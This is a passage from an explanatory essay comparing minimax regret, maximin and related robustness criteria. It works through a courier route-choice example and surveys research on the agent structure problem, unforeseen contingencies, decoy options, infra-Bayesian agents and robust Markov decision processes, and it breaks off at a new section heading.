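This kind of example matters to work on the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem*, a short explainer from the research group Dovetail, describes it as a conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the internal structure of one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) suggests that this structure would have three parts: a model of the world that the system updates from observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results.

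Altair's setup has a class of environments and a class of policies, each with an internal state that changes at every step. He imagines running every policy in every environment for t steps, scoring each policy's overall performance, and discarding the policies that fall too far short of the ideal. This shortfall is close to what regret measures. He then asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

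Whether low regret amounts to robustness depends on the environments. If they are all mazes without loops, and success means reaching the end, a policy that always follows the left wall succeeds every time. Lookup tables are a more general obstacle to equating low regret with robustness, since a big enough table can reproduce the behavior of any successful policy over a finite run.

One of Altair's remedies is to limit the length of a policy's description. A table that covers every possible record quickly becomes enormous. The courier sees a payment of 0, 8 or 10 each day, so by the morning of day 100 there are 3⁹⁹ possible records, or about 10⁴⁷. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives a minimum amount of agent structure for any policy, given the length of its description, how long it has run and how far it falls short of the ideal. He has not defined most of these terms, so he does not yet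 call this a conjecture.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows that observing finitely many inputs and outputs can never exclude a lookup table, but knowing the program's length sometimes can. If n tests involve 2n different strings, even an optimally compressed table needs at least 2n log₂(2n) bits, or about 22,000 bits for 1,000 tests. A shorter program that passes all 1,000 tests must do something other than look up answers. But the function it computes may still match the right one only on the tested inputs.

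Policy D is a two-sentence rule, so any limit that allows C would almost certainly allow D too.

### Robustness as growth in performance

Altair's other remedy is to test policies on a larger class of environments, one that a table would not have enough rows to cover. Cross (2026), in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, bases a definition of robustness on this idea and proves a theorem about it.

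The definition uses a sequence of finite environments M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each containing the one before. The policy receives goals instead of rewards. A starting condition consists of a starting state and a goal, and $I_n$ is the set of all starting conditions in $M_n$. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success:

$$\text{Perf}_n(\pi) = \sum_{i \in I_n} \Pr(\pi \text{ succeeds from } i)$$

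A policy is more robust if its performance grows faster as n increases. Performance can grow at most as fast as the number of starting conditions, and in the slowest case it stops growing after some point.

For example, suppose a town gains a new ring of streets at each stage, traffic runs one way inward, and each goal is a delivery from one address to another. One driver carries written directions for 500 trips and drives straight ahead on all others. As the town grows, this driver completes more deliveries only if some of the new destinations lie straight ahead.

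Cross's proof generalizes this. A lookup table has finitely many rows. Each row includes a full history and a goal, so the whole table mentions only some finite number k of starting conditions. From any other start, the policy never finds a matching row and takes its default action d at every step. It then does exactly as well as the policy $\pi_d$ that always takes d. Therefore

$$\text{Perf}_n(\text{table}) \;\le\; k + \text{Perf}_n(\pi_d)$$

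Since k is fixed, the table's performance grows no faster than the constant-action policy's. So a policy whose performance outgrows that of every constant-action policy cannot be a lookup table.

Such a policy must also choose each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. If it chose only one action on infinitely many inputs, a finite table could list all the other inputs and their actions, with that one action as the default.

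The last step assumes that the policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads its input one character at a time, moving between states, and outputs the action attached to the state where it stops. If it has q states and reads at least q characters, it visits some state twice, so its path contains a loop. Infinitely many inputs lead to each of the two actions, and they cannot all be shorter than q characters, so each action can be reached by a path that contains a loop.

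Cross counts these as two loops because they lead to different actions, but they need not be separate parts of the machine. For example, a machine with two states, "bridge" and "road", that switches state with every character has a single circuit that provides both loops. If the record grows by one character a day, a courier using this machine alternates between the routes and ignores every payment.

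Policies C and D each have two separate loops. C's machine stays in its bridge state until the bridge fails, then moves permanently to its road state. D's machine moves permanently to a bridge state or a road state, depending on the first day's result. The only difference that matters in E3 is that a bridge failure after day 1 moves C's machine from the bridge state to the road state but leaves D's in the bridge state. Having two loops therefore does not guarantee that a policy copes with E3. Cross acknowledges that the result is far from showing that a robust policy is an agent, and says that a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which also have a stack for memory.

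Defining robustness as growth also has weaknesses. A policy that succeeds from 1% of the starting conditions at every stage has the same growth rate as one that always succeeds. A table that performs perfectly up to the millionth stage counts as less robust than either, even if nobody will ever use it beyond the tenth. The definition rewards generalization, but only along a specified sequence of environments, so an event outside that sequence has no effect on the growth rate.

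### Unforeseen contingencies

Economists have studied omissions of this kind because they affect contracts, which cannot cover events that neither party thought of. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) distinguishes an unforeseen event from one that a person has considered and given a probability of zero. Telling someone that an event "might or might not happen" conveys no information about whether it will, but it can change the decision of a person who had not thought of it.

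In their example, someone can spend money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti. The table shows each option's payoffs, with the regret added in brackets.

| State | Umbrella | Save | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, no revolution | 5 (5) | 0 (10) | 10 (0) |
| No rain, no revolution | 6 (4) | 8 (2) | 10 (0) |
| Rain, revolution | 5 (0) | 0 (5) | −100 (105) |
| No rain, revolution | 6 (2) | 8 (0) | −100 (108) |

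A person who thinks only about the weather, and assumes there will be no revolution, considers just the first two rows. Investing has no regret in either, so it looks perfect. Across all four rows, its worst-case regret is 108, while the umbrella has the smallest worst-case regret, at 5.

An incomplete list is not always harmful. Dekel and colleagues point out that nobody choosing a route to work considers every construction site and ambulance that might cause a delay. Leaving these out does not matter if the person has a good estimate of how long each route takes. The omission matters in the Haitian example because a revolution affects one option far more than the others.

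Savage knew that real decisions use incomplete lists. In principle, he wrote, a person could consider every possible state of the world and choose a single policy for the rest of their life. He called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. They consider only a "small world", a simplified problem in which they can compare all the options. Savage could not state general criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice depended on judgment and experience.

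Savage also noticed that the payoffs in a small world hide uncertainty. In his example, Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible at the same price. The convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones gets the long vacation he hopes for, so its payoff is uncertain even though both cars seem to offer definite pleasures. A regret table has the same problem, because each payoff may depend on things that have no row in the table. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern followers of Savage apply his theory as if it were right in every situation, although he restricted it to small worlds.

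Perhaps planners could add a row for whatever they have overlooked. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, prove a theorem that shows why this is difficult. In the standard model of knowledge, there is a set of possible states, and an event is a set of some of those states. They make three assumptions about a person who is unaware of an event:

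- The person does not know that the event has happened, and does not know that they do not know it.
- The person never knows that they are unaware of that particular event.
- The person is also unaware of being unaware of it.

One example is a person having a house built who does not foresee that city regulations forbid the planned driveway. They may well suspect that they have overlooked something, but they cannot know that it is a rule about driveways.

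Let U be the event that the person is unaware of the driveway rule, and suppose that U is true. The third assumption implies that the person is unaware of U, and the first then implies that they do not know that they do not know U. But the second assumption implies that "the person does not know U" is true in every state. The standard model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, so the person must know that they do not know U. This is a contradiction, so U can never be true, and nobody in the model is ever unaware of anything.

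Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem requires the three assumptions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the person considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the assumptions hold in the actual state and the person is unaware of something. They also prove a new impossibility result for kinds of awareness where anyone aware of a compound statement must be aware of its parts, but argue that some kinds of awareness don't meet this condition. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoid the problem with a more general model.

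An analyst can use such models to describe what somebody else has overlooked, as the Haitian table does, but the models do not help the investor write the missing rows.

### Robustness and surprise in engineering

Some engineers use separate words for coping with expected disturbances and coping with surprises. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes robust systems as those that absorb a greater range of disrupting events. He contrasts this with the ability to keep functioning when surprised, which he calls graceful extensibility. An emergency room shows graceful extensibility if its staff find new ways of working when a mass-casualty event overwhelms the usual ones. A brittle system's performance collapses once events push it past its limits.

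In these terms, D is brittle and C is less so. If the bridge closes for the last k days of the job, D loses 8k, while C loses 8 however large k is. D also carries on as before after receiving no pay for 50 days in a row. This fits a pattern Woods calls getting stuck in outdated approaches, in which an organization keeps to its methods while evidence accumulates that the world has changed. He gives the Columbia space shuttle accident as an example.

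In Woods's vocabulary, low regret over a set can be a fair measure of robustness, and the critics want a different property. Part of the disagreement is then about what "robustness" means. But the practical question remains, because Woods also argues that every system eventually meets events outside its limits, that the limits move, and that the people responsible tend to be overconfident about where those limits are.

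Woods's evidence is mostly case studies, for example of hospitals, military surprises and the teams that run large computer systems. Some of those teams deliberately accept small failures during normal operation to practice recovering from them. The cases suggest that preparation can help with surprises nobody has specifically predicted, but they do not provide a number to compare with regret. Woods proposes measuring how much capacity to respond a system has left, relative to what it will need for current and upcoming demands. This does not require a list of particular events, but somebody must still estimate the demands.

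### Enlarging the set

The obvious reply to all these examples, and the one Savage gave, is to add the missing environment. In his example, a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl of five may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet. The cook's list then needs four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the sixth egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Savage thought this solution worked in general.

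Enlarging the set works for the courier. Once E3 is on the list, D's worst-case regret is 400 and C's is still 8, so minimax regret selects C. The critics reply that somebody had to think of E3 first, and that the courier needs a policy that copes with an omission before anyone has noticed it.

One way to avoid leaving states out is to define a state as a list of the payoffs each available act would yield, a suggestion by Peter Fishburn that Dekel and colleagues describe. The set of all such lists is complete, because any event, foreseen or not, can affect the person only through those payoffs. But with a complete set, worst-case regret can't help the person choose between the acts. If payoffs can lie anywhere between −100 and 10, then for each of the three acts there is a state in which it yields −100 and another act yields 10, so all three have a worst-case regret of 110.

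Something similar happens if the courier's list includes every possible calendar of open and closed days. B's worst-case regret is then 200, and C's is 206, which occurs when the bridge is closed only on day 1. No deterministic policy can do better than B, since the bridge might be closed on exactly the days the courier takes it and open on all the others. Minimax regret now ranks B, which never tries the bridge, above C. Trying the bridge is worthwhile only if today's result is evidence about tomorrow's, and nothing in the full list of calendars connects the two.

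A better answer for defenders of regret is to enlarge the set and also weaken the comparator. The weighting method used in online learning comes within 59 of the better single route on every calendar, so the guarantee covers E3 even if nobody thought of E3 in advance. The better single route in E3 is the road, which earns 800, so the method earns at least 741 on average, compared with 500 for D.

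This answers much of the objection, but somebody must still foresee which routes will exist, what they can pay and whether today's choice affects tomorrow's payments. The guarantee does not cover the money lost by ignoring a ferry that starts running on day 30 and pays 15 a day, or by taking a crossing that wrecks the van.

Another option is to plan for revising the list. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) model a person who discovers new acts and consequences. For instance, Columbus could allow for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent. In their model, a state specifies one consequence for each act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight.

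Under their axioms, the person keeps the relative probabilities of the old states and moves some probability to the new ones. If rain and no rain were equally likely before the investor thought of revolutions, they remain equally likely if there is no revolution. The theory does not determine how much probability the new states receive, and the investor's choice depends on it. If a revolution is equally likely in either kind of weather, investing has the highest expected payoff only when the probability of a revolution is below about 4%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine people's initial probabilities either. Their later work (2016) models people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who therefore hold beliefs about how likely such a discovery is.

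People who expect surprises may also want to keep their options open. Dekel and colleagues discuss a theory by David Kreps in which a person's wish for flexibility reveals that they anticipate contingencies they cannot name. Such a person would choose C over D. C and D tie on E1 and E2, but D gives up one route after the first day, while C keeps the option of leaving the bridge.

Flexibility usually has a drawback, however. C never returns to the bridge after a failure. Suppose a more persistent courier tries the bridge again every tenth day, from day 11 to day 91, and keeps using it if it pays. If the bridge is closed only on day 1, this courier has a regret of 26, against 206 for C. In E2, where the bridge never opens, the repeated attempts raise regret from 8 to 80. A designer who ranks policies by worst-case regret over E1 and E2 would reject the persistent courier, because the extra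 attempts only lose money in those two cases.

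## The case for guaranteeing outcomes instead of limiting regret

Some critics accept the list of environments but object to judging robustness by regret. They consider a policy robust if it achieves an acceptable result in every environment, regardless of what the best policy would have earned there.

Maximin is the rule closest to this view. It picks the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest. In the courier's original problem, where the bridge is either always open (E1) or always closed (E2), maximin picks policy B, which always takes the road and guarantees 800. Policy C, which tries the bridge first, guarantees only 792. Minimax regret picks C, whose worst-case regret is 8, compared with 200 for B.

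B gives up 200 in E1 to avoid losing 8 in E2, which a defender of regret will count against it. For someone who wants a guarantee, whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the courier needs the 8 for. Suppose the courier owes 800 on the van and will lose it if the payment falls short. A courier who chooses C then loses the van in E2, and the 1,000 that C would have earned in E1 is no help.

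The defender can reply that the payoffs were incomplete. If losing the van costs 500, C's value in E2 is 292 and its regret there is 508, so minimax regret also picks B. Maximin also goes further than the wish for an acceptable result requires. If the courier needs only 700, both policies are sufficient with the original payoffs, but maximin still picks B and gives up the extra 200 that C might earn.

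*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. For example, they agree when the optimal value is the same in every environment, because the lowest value and the largest regret then occur in the same environment.

Even when the rules disagree, low regret limits how far a policy can fall short of the best guarantee. Suppose policy π has a regret of at most ε in every environment, and let m be the maximin policy. Then in every environment E,

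$$V^{\pi}(E) \;\ge\; V^*(E) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V^{m}(E) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \min_{E'} V^{m}(E') - \varepsilon$$

So π guarantees at most ε less than m does. C's guarantee is exactly 8 below B's. A good guarantee does not imply low regret, since B has the best guarantee and a regret of 200. Choosing by minimax regret therefore lowers the guarantee only a little when the smallest achievable worst-case regret is low, but may lower it a lot when that regret is high.

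### When every policy fails

Suppose that in an environment E4, a flood closes both routes for all 100 days. Every courier policy then earns nothing and so has zero regret. C also has zero regret in E1, where it earns 1,000, so a policy with zero regret can have succeeded completely or failed completely.

Defenders of regret correctly answer that E4 gives no reason to prefer one of these policies to another. But people also ask about robustness when deciding whether to take on a job at all. Suppose that before day 1 the courier could instead commit to a warehouse job that pays 3 a day.

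| Policy | Value in E1 | Value in E2 | Value in E4 | Lowest value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| C | 1,000 | 792 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Warehouse | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 700 |

Maximin picks the warehouse job. Minimax regret picks B or C, which tie, and the courier may end up with nothing. If 300 is enough to live on, the warehouse job is robust in the ordinary sense. The failure in E4 does count as regret once the courier can avoid it, but minimax regret still weighs that loss of 300 against the 700 the courier would give up in E1 by taking the warehouse job.

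Without the warehouse job, maximin cannot choose between B and C, because both guarantee 0. If one of them earned a single coin more during the flood, maximin would choose it for that coin alone. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the same problem in energy planning. The cost of building hydrogen infrastructure varies between scenarios but doesn't depend on how much generating capacity the planners choose. Under minimax cost, which is maximin applied to costs, it could still affect the choice of capacity. Regret removes any cost that is the same for every option, just as it removed the tax in Savage's coin game.

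Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax cost and 0.329 under minimax regret. Minimax regret came close to the best possible average, 0.325, which is achieved by always choosing the option with the lowest average cost. But minimax cost aims to reduce the worst-case cost rather than the average, so this result need not persuade someone who wants a guarantee.

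Puppe and Schlag (2006) re-examined the axioms from which John Milnor had derived the maximin rule. They found that the axioms still lead to maximin if the payoffs achievable in different scenarios overlap. If some scenarios always have lower payoffs than all the others, the axioms also allow maximin to ignore those scenarios.

Hopeless scenarios also explain why maximin can make evidence useless, which was one of Savage's objections to it. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski considers choosing a medical treatment after a randomized trial. If the set of scenarios includes one in which every treatment fails completely, every way of using the trial data has the same worst result, so maximin gives no reason to look at the data. In balanced trials, minimax regret leads to something close to the common practice of choosing the treatment with the better average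 result. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) also uses minimax regret to avoid the failure to learn that is typical of maximin models.

Another of Manski's examples is more favorable to maximin. Judges in Utah sentenced 11% of a group of young offenders to confinement. Of those confined, 23% committed no new offense within two years, compared with 41% of the others. Suppose a policymaker must impose one kind of sentence on all offenders and assumes nothing about how they would have behaved under the sentence they did not receive.

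| Sentence for everybody | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | 2.5% | 91.5% | 45 points |
| No confinement | 36.5% | 47.5% | 55 points |

The lowest possible success rate for confinement is 0.11 × 0.23, or 2.5%, which assumes that everyone else would have reoffended if confined. The highest assumes that none of them would have. Manski calculates that minimax regret selects confinement. Under the same bounds, maximin selects no confinement, which guarantees a success rate of 36.5% instead of 2.5%. The smallest achievable regret here is large, and minimax regret gives up most of the success rate that could be guaranteed for one that nobody has observed.

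### Options that nobody takes

Regret compares a policy with the best available alternative, so adding an alternative can change how the existing ones rank. Suppose option a pays 10 in the first of two scenarios and 4 in the second, and option b pays 6 and 7. Option c, which pays 0 and 12, may or may not be available.

| Option | Payoffs | Lowest payoff | Worst-case regret without c | Worst-case regret with c |
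|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (10, 4) | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| b | (6, 7) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| c | (0, 12) | 0 | – | 10 |

Without c, minimax regret picks a. Adding c raises the best payoff in the second scenario from 7 to 12, and minimax regret then picks b, even though neither rule picks c and adding it doesn't change the payoffs of a and b or how likely the scenarios are. Maximin picks b in both cases. As *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, adding or removing options never changes how maximin ranks the others.

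The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. He felt that under a reasonable rule, the presence of an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond this feeling. Defenders of regret can add that the dependence is intended, because regret measures how far a choice falls short of what was achievable. With c available, someone who gets 4 in the second scenario has missed 12 instead of 7.

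The influence of other options also has limits. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) derives the rule from axioms that replace Chernoff's condition with weaker ones. Under one of these, as Anderson and Zachary explain, a new option cannot affect the choice among the old ones if, in each scenario, some old option is at least as good. Option c affects the choice only because it is the best option in one scenario. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar axiom.

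That leaves the choice open to manipulation by anyone who can add options to the list. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the unique best one in at least one scenario, adding a suitable decoy can make it the minimax-regret choice. The planners choosing between three dikes would have picked the medium one. Suppose a firm that wants to build the low dike also proposes a scheme with a net benefit of 25 if the sea rises little and −20 otherwise. The low dike's worst-case regret becomes 16, against 22 for the medium dike, 27 for the high one and 28 for the decoy. The planners now build the low dike, whose net benefit is −6 if the sea rises a lot. Maximin picks the medium dike with or without the decoy.

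This concern matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used worst-case regret to decide each year which network projects to start. In an example by Anderson and Zachary with three independent projects, X, Y and Z, planners using this criterion build only Y if Z is an option, and both X and Y if it is not. They don't build Z in either case.

Comparing options two at a time doesn't solve the problem. If three options pay (3, 3, 0), (1, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 2) in three scenarios, pairwise minimax regret ranks the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

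Combining the regrets differently wouldn't repair the rule either. Anderson and Zachary prove that any continuous rule based on regrets that meets Chernoff's condition amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. Planners turned to minimax regret to avoid doing that. Measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one does make a single decoy less effective, though.

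Even where manipulation is not a concern, maximin may be preferable because it can be easier to compute. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), which studies medical plans that adjust a patient's treatment over time, adopts maximin partly because the regret of one plan depends on the value of every other plan. Under maximin, if the worst case at each step is independent of the worst case at other steps, an analyst can work backwards from the last decision, as in an ordinary planning problem.

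Chernoff's objection is weaker for an agent whose comparator is the best of all possible policies than for a committee comparing proposals, because nobody can add a decoy to a set that already includes every policy. But a new action, such as taking a ferry that has just started running, can still change the ranking of policies that never use it.

### Forecasts of unknown accuracy

Minimax regret can be less cautious than simply trusting a forecast, even though it has a reputation for caution. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, study decisions that rely on machine-learning predictions, which are often accurate but come without a useful limit on their error. In a small example of what can go wrong, a delivery company is choosing a site for its depot. The table shows the profit from each site.

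| Site | Demand as forecast | Slump | Boom | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Ring road | 9 | 1 | 18 | 4 |
| Airport | 3 | 0 | 22 | 7 |

A manager who trusts the forecast builds in the center, which is also the best site in a slump. The minimax regret choice is the ring road, which earns less than the center both when the forecast is right and in a slump. It is chosen because the center earns 10 less than the airport in a boom, and a missed gain in good times counts as much toward regret as an avoidable loss in bad times.

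In a geometric example from Kurtz and van Parys, a planner places a hub to serve customers whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from it. The average dissatisfaction is the variance of the customers' locations plus the squared distance from the hub to their average location. The hub's position doesn't change the variance, so the variance doesn't affect regret. The regret-optimal hub is therefore at the center of all the average locations that the planner considers possible. Worst-case dissatisfaction includes the variance, so minimizing it may require a different hub. In their example, the regret-optimal hub had higher worst-case dissatisfaction than the hub based on the forecast, whatever the size of the forecast error.

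Their remedy is to change the comparator. Let $P_\gamma$ be the set of possibilities within a distance γ of the forecast, and let f(x, p) be the cost of decision x if p is true. The adversarial regret of x is

$$A(x,\gamma) = \max_{p \in P_\gamma} f(x,p) - \min_{x'} \max_{p \in P_\gamma} f(x',p)$$

The adversarial regret of a decision x is its worst-case cost for errors up to γ, minus the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve for the same errors. Because γ is unknown, globalized adversarial regret optimization is a method for finding the decision whose adversarial regret stays small for every γ. Its simplest form minimizes the largest adversarial regret over all γ. Other versions allow the regret to grow with the error or with the best achievable worst-case cost.

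For the depot, the center has no gap if the forecast is exactly right and none if a slump and a boom are both possible, so the method picks the center. In the hub example, the method found a location whose gap is at most about 0.046 for every size of error. The forecast-based hub does better when the forecast is exactly right, and a hub designed for large errors does better when errors are large, but each has a bigger gap at other error sizes.

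Kurtz and van Parys do not promise that the gap will be small. If customers could be any distance away, for instance, there may be no hub with a bounded gap. The guarantee also depends on the chosen measure of distance from the forecast.

### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent that uses maximin over a fixed list cannot learn which parts of the list are relevant. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, combines worst-case evaluation with learning. Kosoy explained the motivation on the podcast AXRP. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. This works well if one of the hypotheses describes the world exactly, but the world is too complex for that, so the usual guarantees fail.

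In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero and the others could be anything. An ordinary probability distribution would have to assign probabilities to the other bits too, so the infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are zero. The set is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set and picks the one with the highest score. It can also hold several such hypotheses, assign probabilities to them, and learn from experience which ones fit.

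If the agent updates every distribution in a set separately, it may abandon a plan it judged best at the start, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The theory prevents this by having the agent keep a record of the reward it would have expected in the situations an observation has ruled out, so that it continues to judge the worst case over the whole plan.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working version for simple repeated choices. They first confirmed that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its set contains a single element. They then gave it two slot-machine arms that pay 1 or nothing. An unknown mechanism resets each arm's chance of winning at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2.

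The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 a step, when arm 1 pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior led it to arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5 a step, so Aryal and colleagues report that the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2. Maximin also doesn't minimize worst-case regret here. An agent that picks arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise has a worst-case regret of about 0.19 a step, although its guaranteed average falls to about 0.36.

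A separate experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its reasoning about predictors more than its ability to cope with unknowns.

In the most informative experiment, the better of two arms could be a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm more likely to give 1 also had a small chance of giving −1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and prepared for the worse of the two possibilities. The table gives the results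 for agents that always took the action they currently rated highest.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

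The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. An agent that keeps pulling that arm has only about a 37% chance of surviving all 100 pulls (0.99^100). The Bayesian agent with the wrong expectation seems to have kept pulling it, becoming more confident with every safe pull until a catastrophe corrected its expectation.

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this without knowing how common risky worlds were, but in safe worlds its caution made its median regret about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. It also did no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. Since the trap was among its hypotheses, the experiment does not show how it would handle a danger that was not.

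The experiment shows the danger of relying on a confident but wrong probability, but it doesn't favor maximin over minimax regret. Over 100 pulls, always pulling the lower-paying arm has a regret of at most 40, while always pulling the other arm has a regret of up to 960. An agent limited to those two policies would therefore choose the lower-paying arm under either rule.

### Measuring regret against a guarantee

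Regret can also be combined with guarantees by comparing worst-case values, as Dong and colleagues do. They study robust Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of moving between states may differ from a standard model by a limited amount. They prove that the best policy for the standard model can do worse, in the worst case, than choosing actions at random. Their algorithm trains only in the standard model, but its total regret on worst-case values grows roughly like √K over K episodes, so its guarantee approaches the best available.

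In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy let the agent learn while the environment is actually working against it. The agent has a class of models, each of which assigns a set of possible outcome distributions to every action. An adversary may pick any distribution from the true model's set at each step and may react to what the agent has done before. Regret is then

$$\text{Regret}_T = T \cdot \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

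where M(a) is the set that the true model M assigns to action a. The comparator knows the true model but not the adversary's choices. Unlike ordinary regret, this quantity can be negative, because the agent may earn more than the guarantee if the environment turns out to be kinder than the worst case.

Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the guarantee because the usual comparator in adversarial problems, the best policy in hindsight, is too demanding. For some robust decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, regret against the guarantee over T episodes grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is too slow for practical use.

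*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a narrower problem, in which the agent's actions have no lasting effects and the average outcome of each action satisfies linear equations that the agent has to learn. Regret again grows roughly like √T, which is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so efficient learning against a guarantee may not extend much further.

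This kind of regret can be more or less demanding, depending on how the designer divides the uncertainty into models. The agent must learn which model is correct, but it only has to withstand the uncertainty within that model. If E1 and E2 belong to a single model, B matches the best guarantee and has no regret. If each is a separate model, the best guarantee in E1 is 1,000, and B's regret there is 200 again.

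A model between these extremes might specify that the bridge is open with a probability of at least 0.9 each day, and leave the exact probability to an adversary. Taking the bridge then guarantees an average of at least 9 a day, so an agent with low regret has to discover this and earn close to 900 over 100 days. B, which still earns 800, would no longer have low regret. But if the designer's models allow almost anything, the best guarantee may be close to nothing, and an agent can have low regret while achieving very little.

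## How the length of the horizon changes the verdict

Most of the courier's regrets so far are totals over 100 days. That number was arbitrary, and whether a policy's regret is low depends on it; changing it can even reverse the ranking of two policies. In the original problem, where the bridge is either always open (E1) or always closed (E2), policy B (always the road) has a worst-case regret of 2T over T days, while that of policy C (the bridge until it fails to pay) is 8. B is therefore better for jobs of up to three days, the two tie at four, and C is better for longer jobs.

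A longer horizon can also favor B. In E3, where the bridge closes permanently on day 51, B has a regret of 100 over the first 50 days. Policy D, which commits to the bridge after one success, has none. After the closure, D's regret grows by 8 a day while B's stays at 100, so D's regret passes B's on day 63 and reaches 400 by day 100.

Regret can even fall as the horizon lengthens, because the comparator also depends on T. Suppose a courier who earns 10 a day can spend the first day, unpaid, building a loading ramp that raises later earnings to 12 a day. Building the ramp has a regret of 10 over one day, 2 over five days, and none over six days or more.

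### Harm after the horizon

Regret over T steps does not count anything that happens after step T. Suppose a customer offers the courier a 30-day contract to carry heavier loads for 1 more a day, and the strain on the van leads to a repair bill of 100 on day 31. Over 30 days, accepting the contract has zero regret and refusing it has a regret of 30. Over 31 days, accepting has a regret of 70 and refusing has none. The 30-day figures would be the same if the bill were a million. Adding a day to the horizon fixes this case only for someone who knows when the bill will arrive.

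Control engineers have a more general remedy. Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2023), in *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon*, study a controller that plans T steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each plan aims for low regret against a clairvoyant policy that knows every disturbance in advance. They add two requirements:

- Each plan must end in a safe set, meaning a set of states from which a simple backup controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.
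- Each plan pays a charge that depends on its final state and is large enough to cover the regret still to come.

Martin and colleagues prove that this controller always stays within its safety limits and that its regret against a clairvoyant with an infinite horizon is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total energy of the disturbances. If the disturbances never die away, that bound keeps growing. The designers must also know the system's equations, because they derive the charge and the safe set from them. For the courier, the equivalent would be a charge of 100 for ending day 30 with a strained van, which only somebody who knows about the strain can impose.

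### What a growth rate promises at a given time

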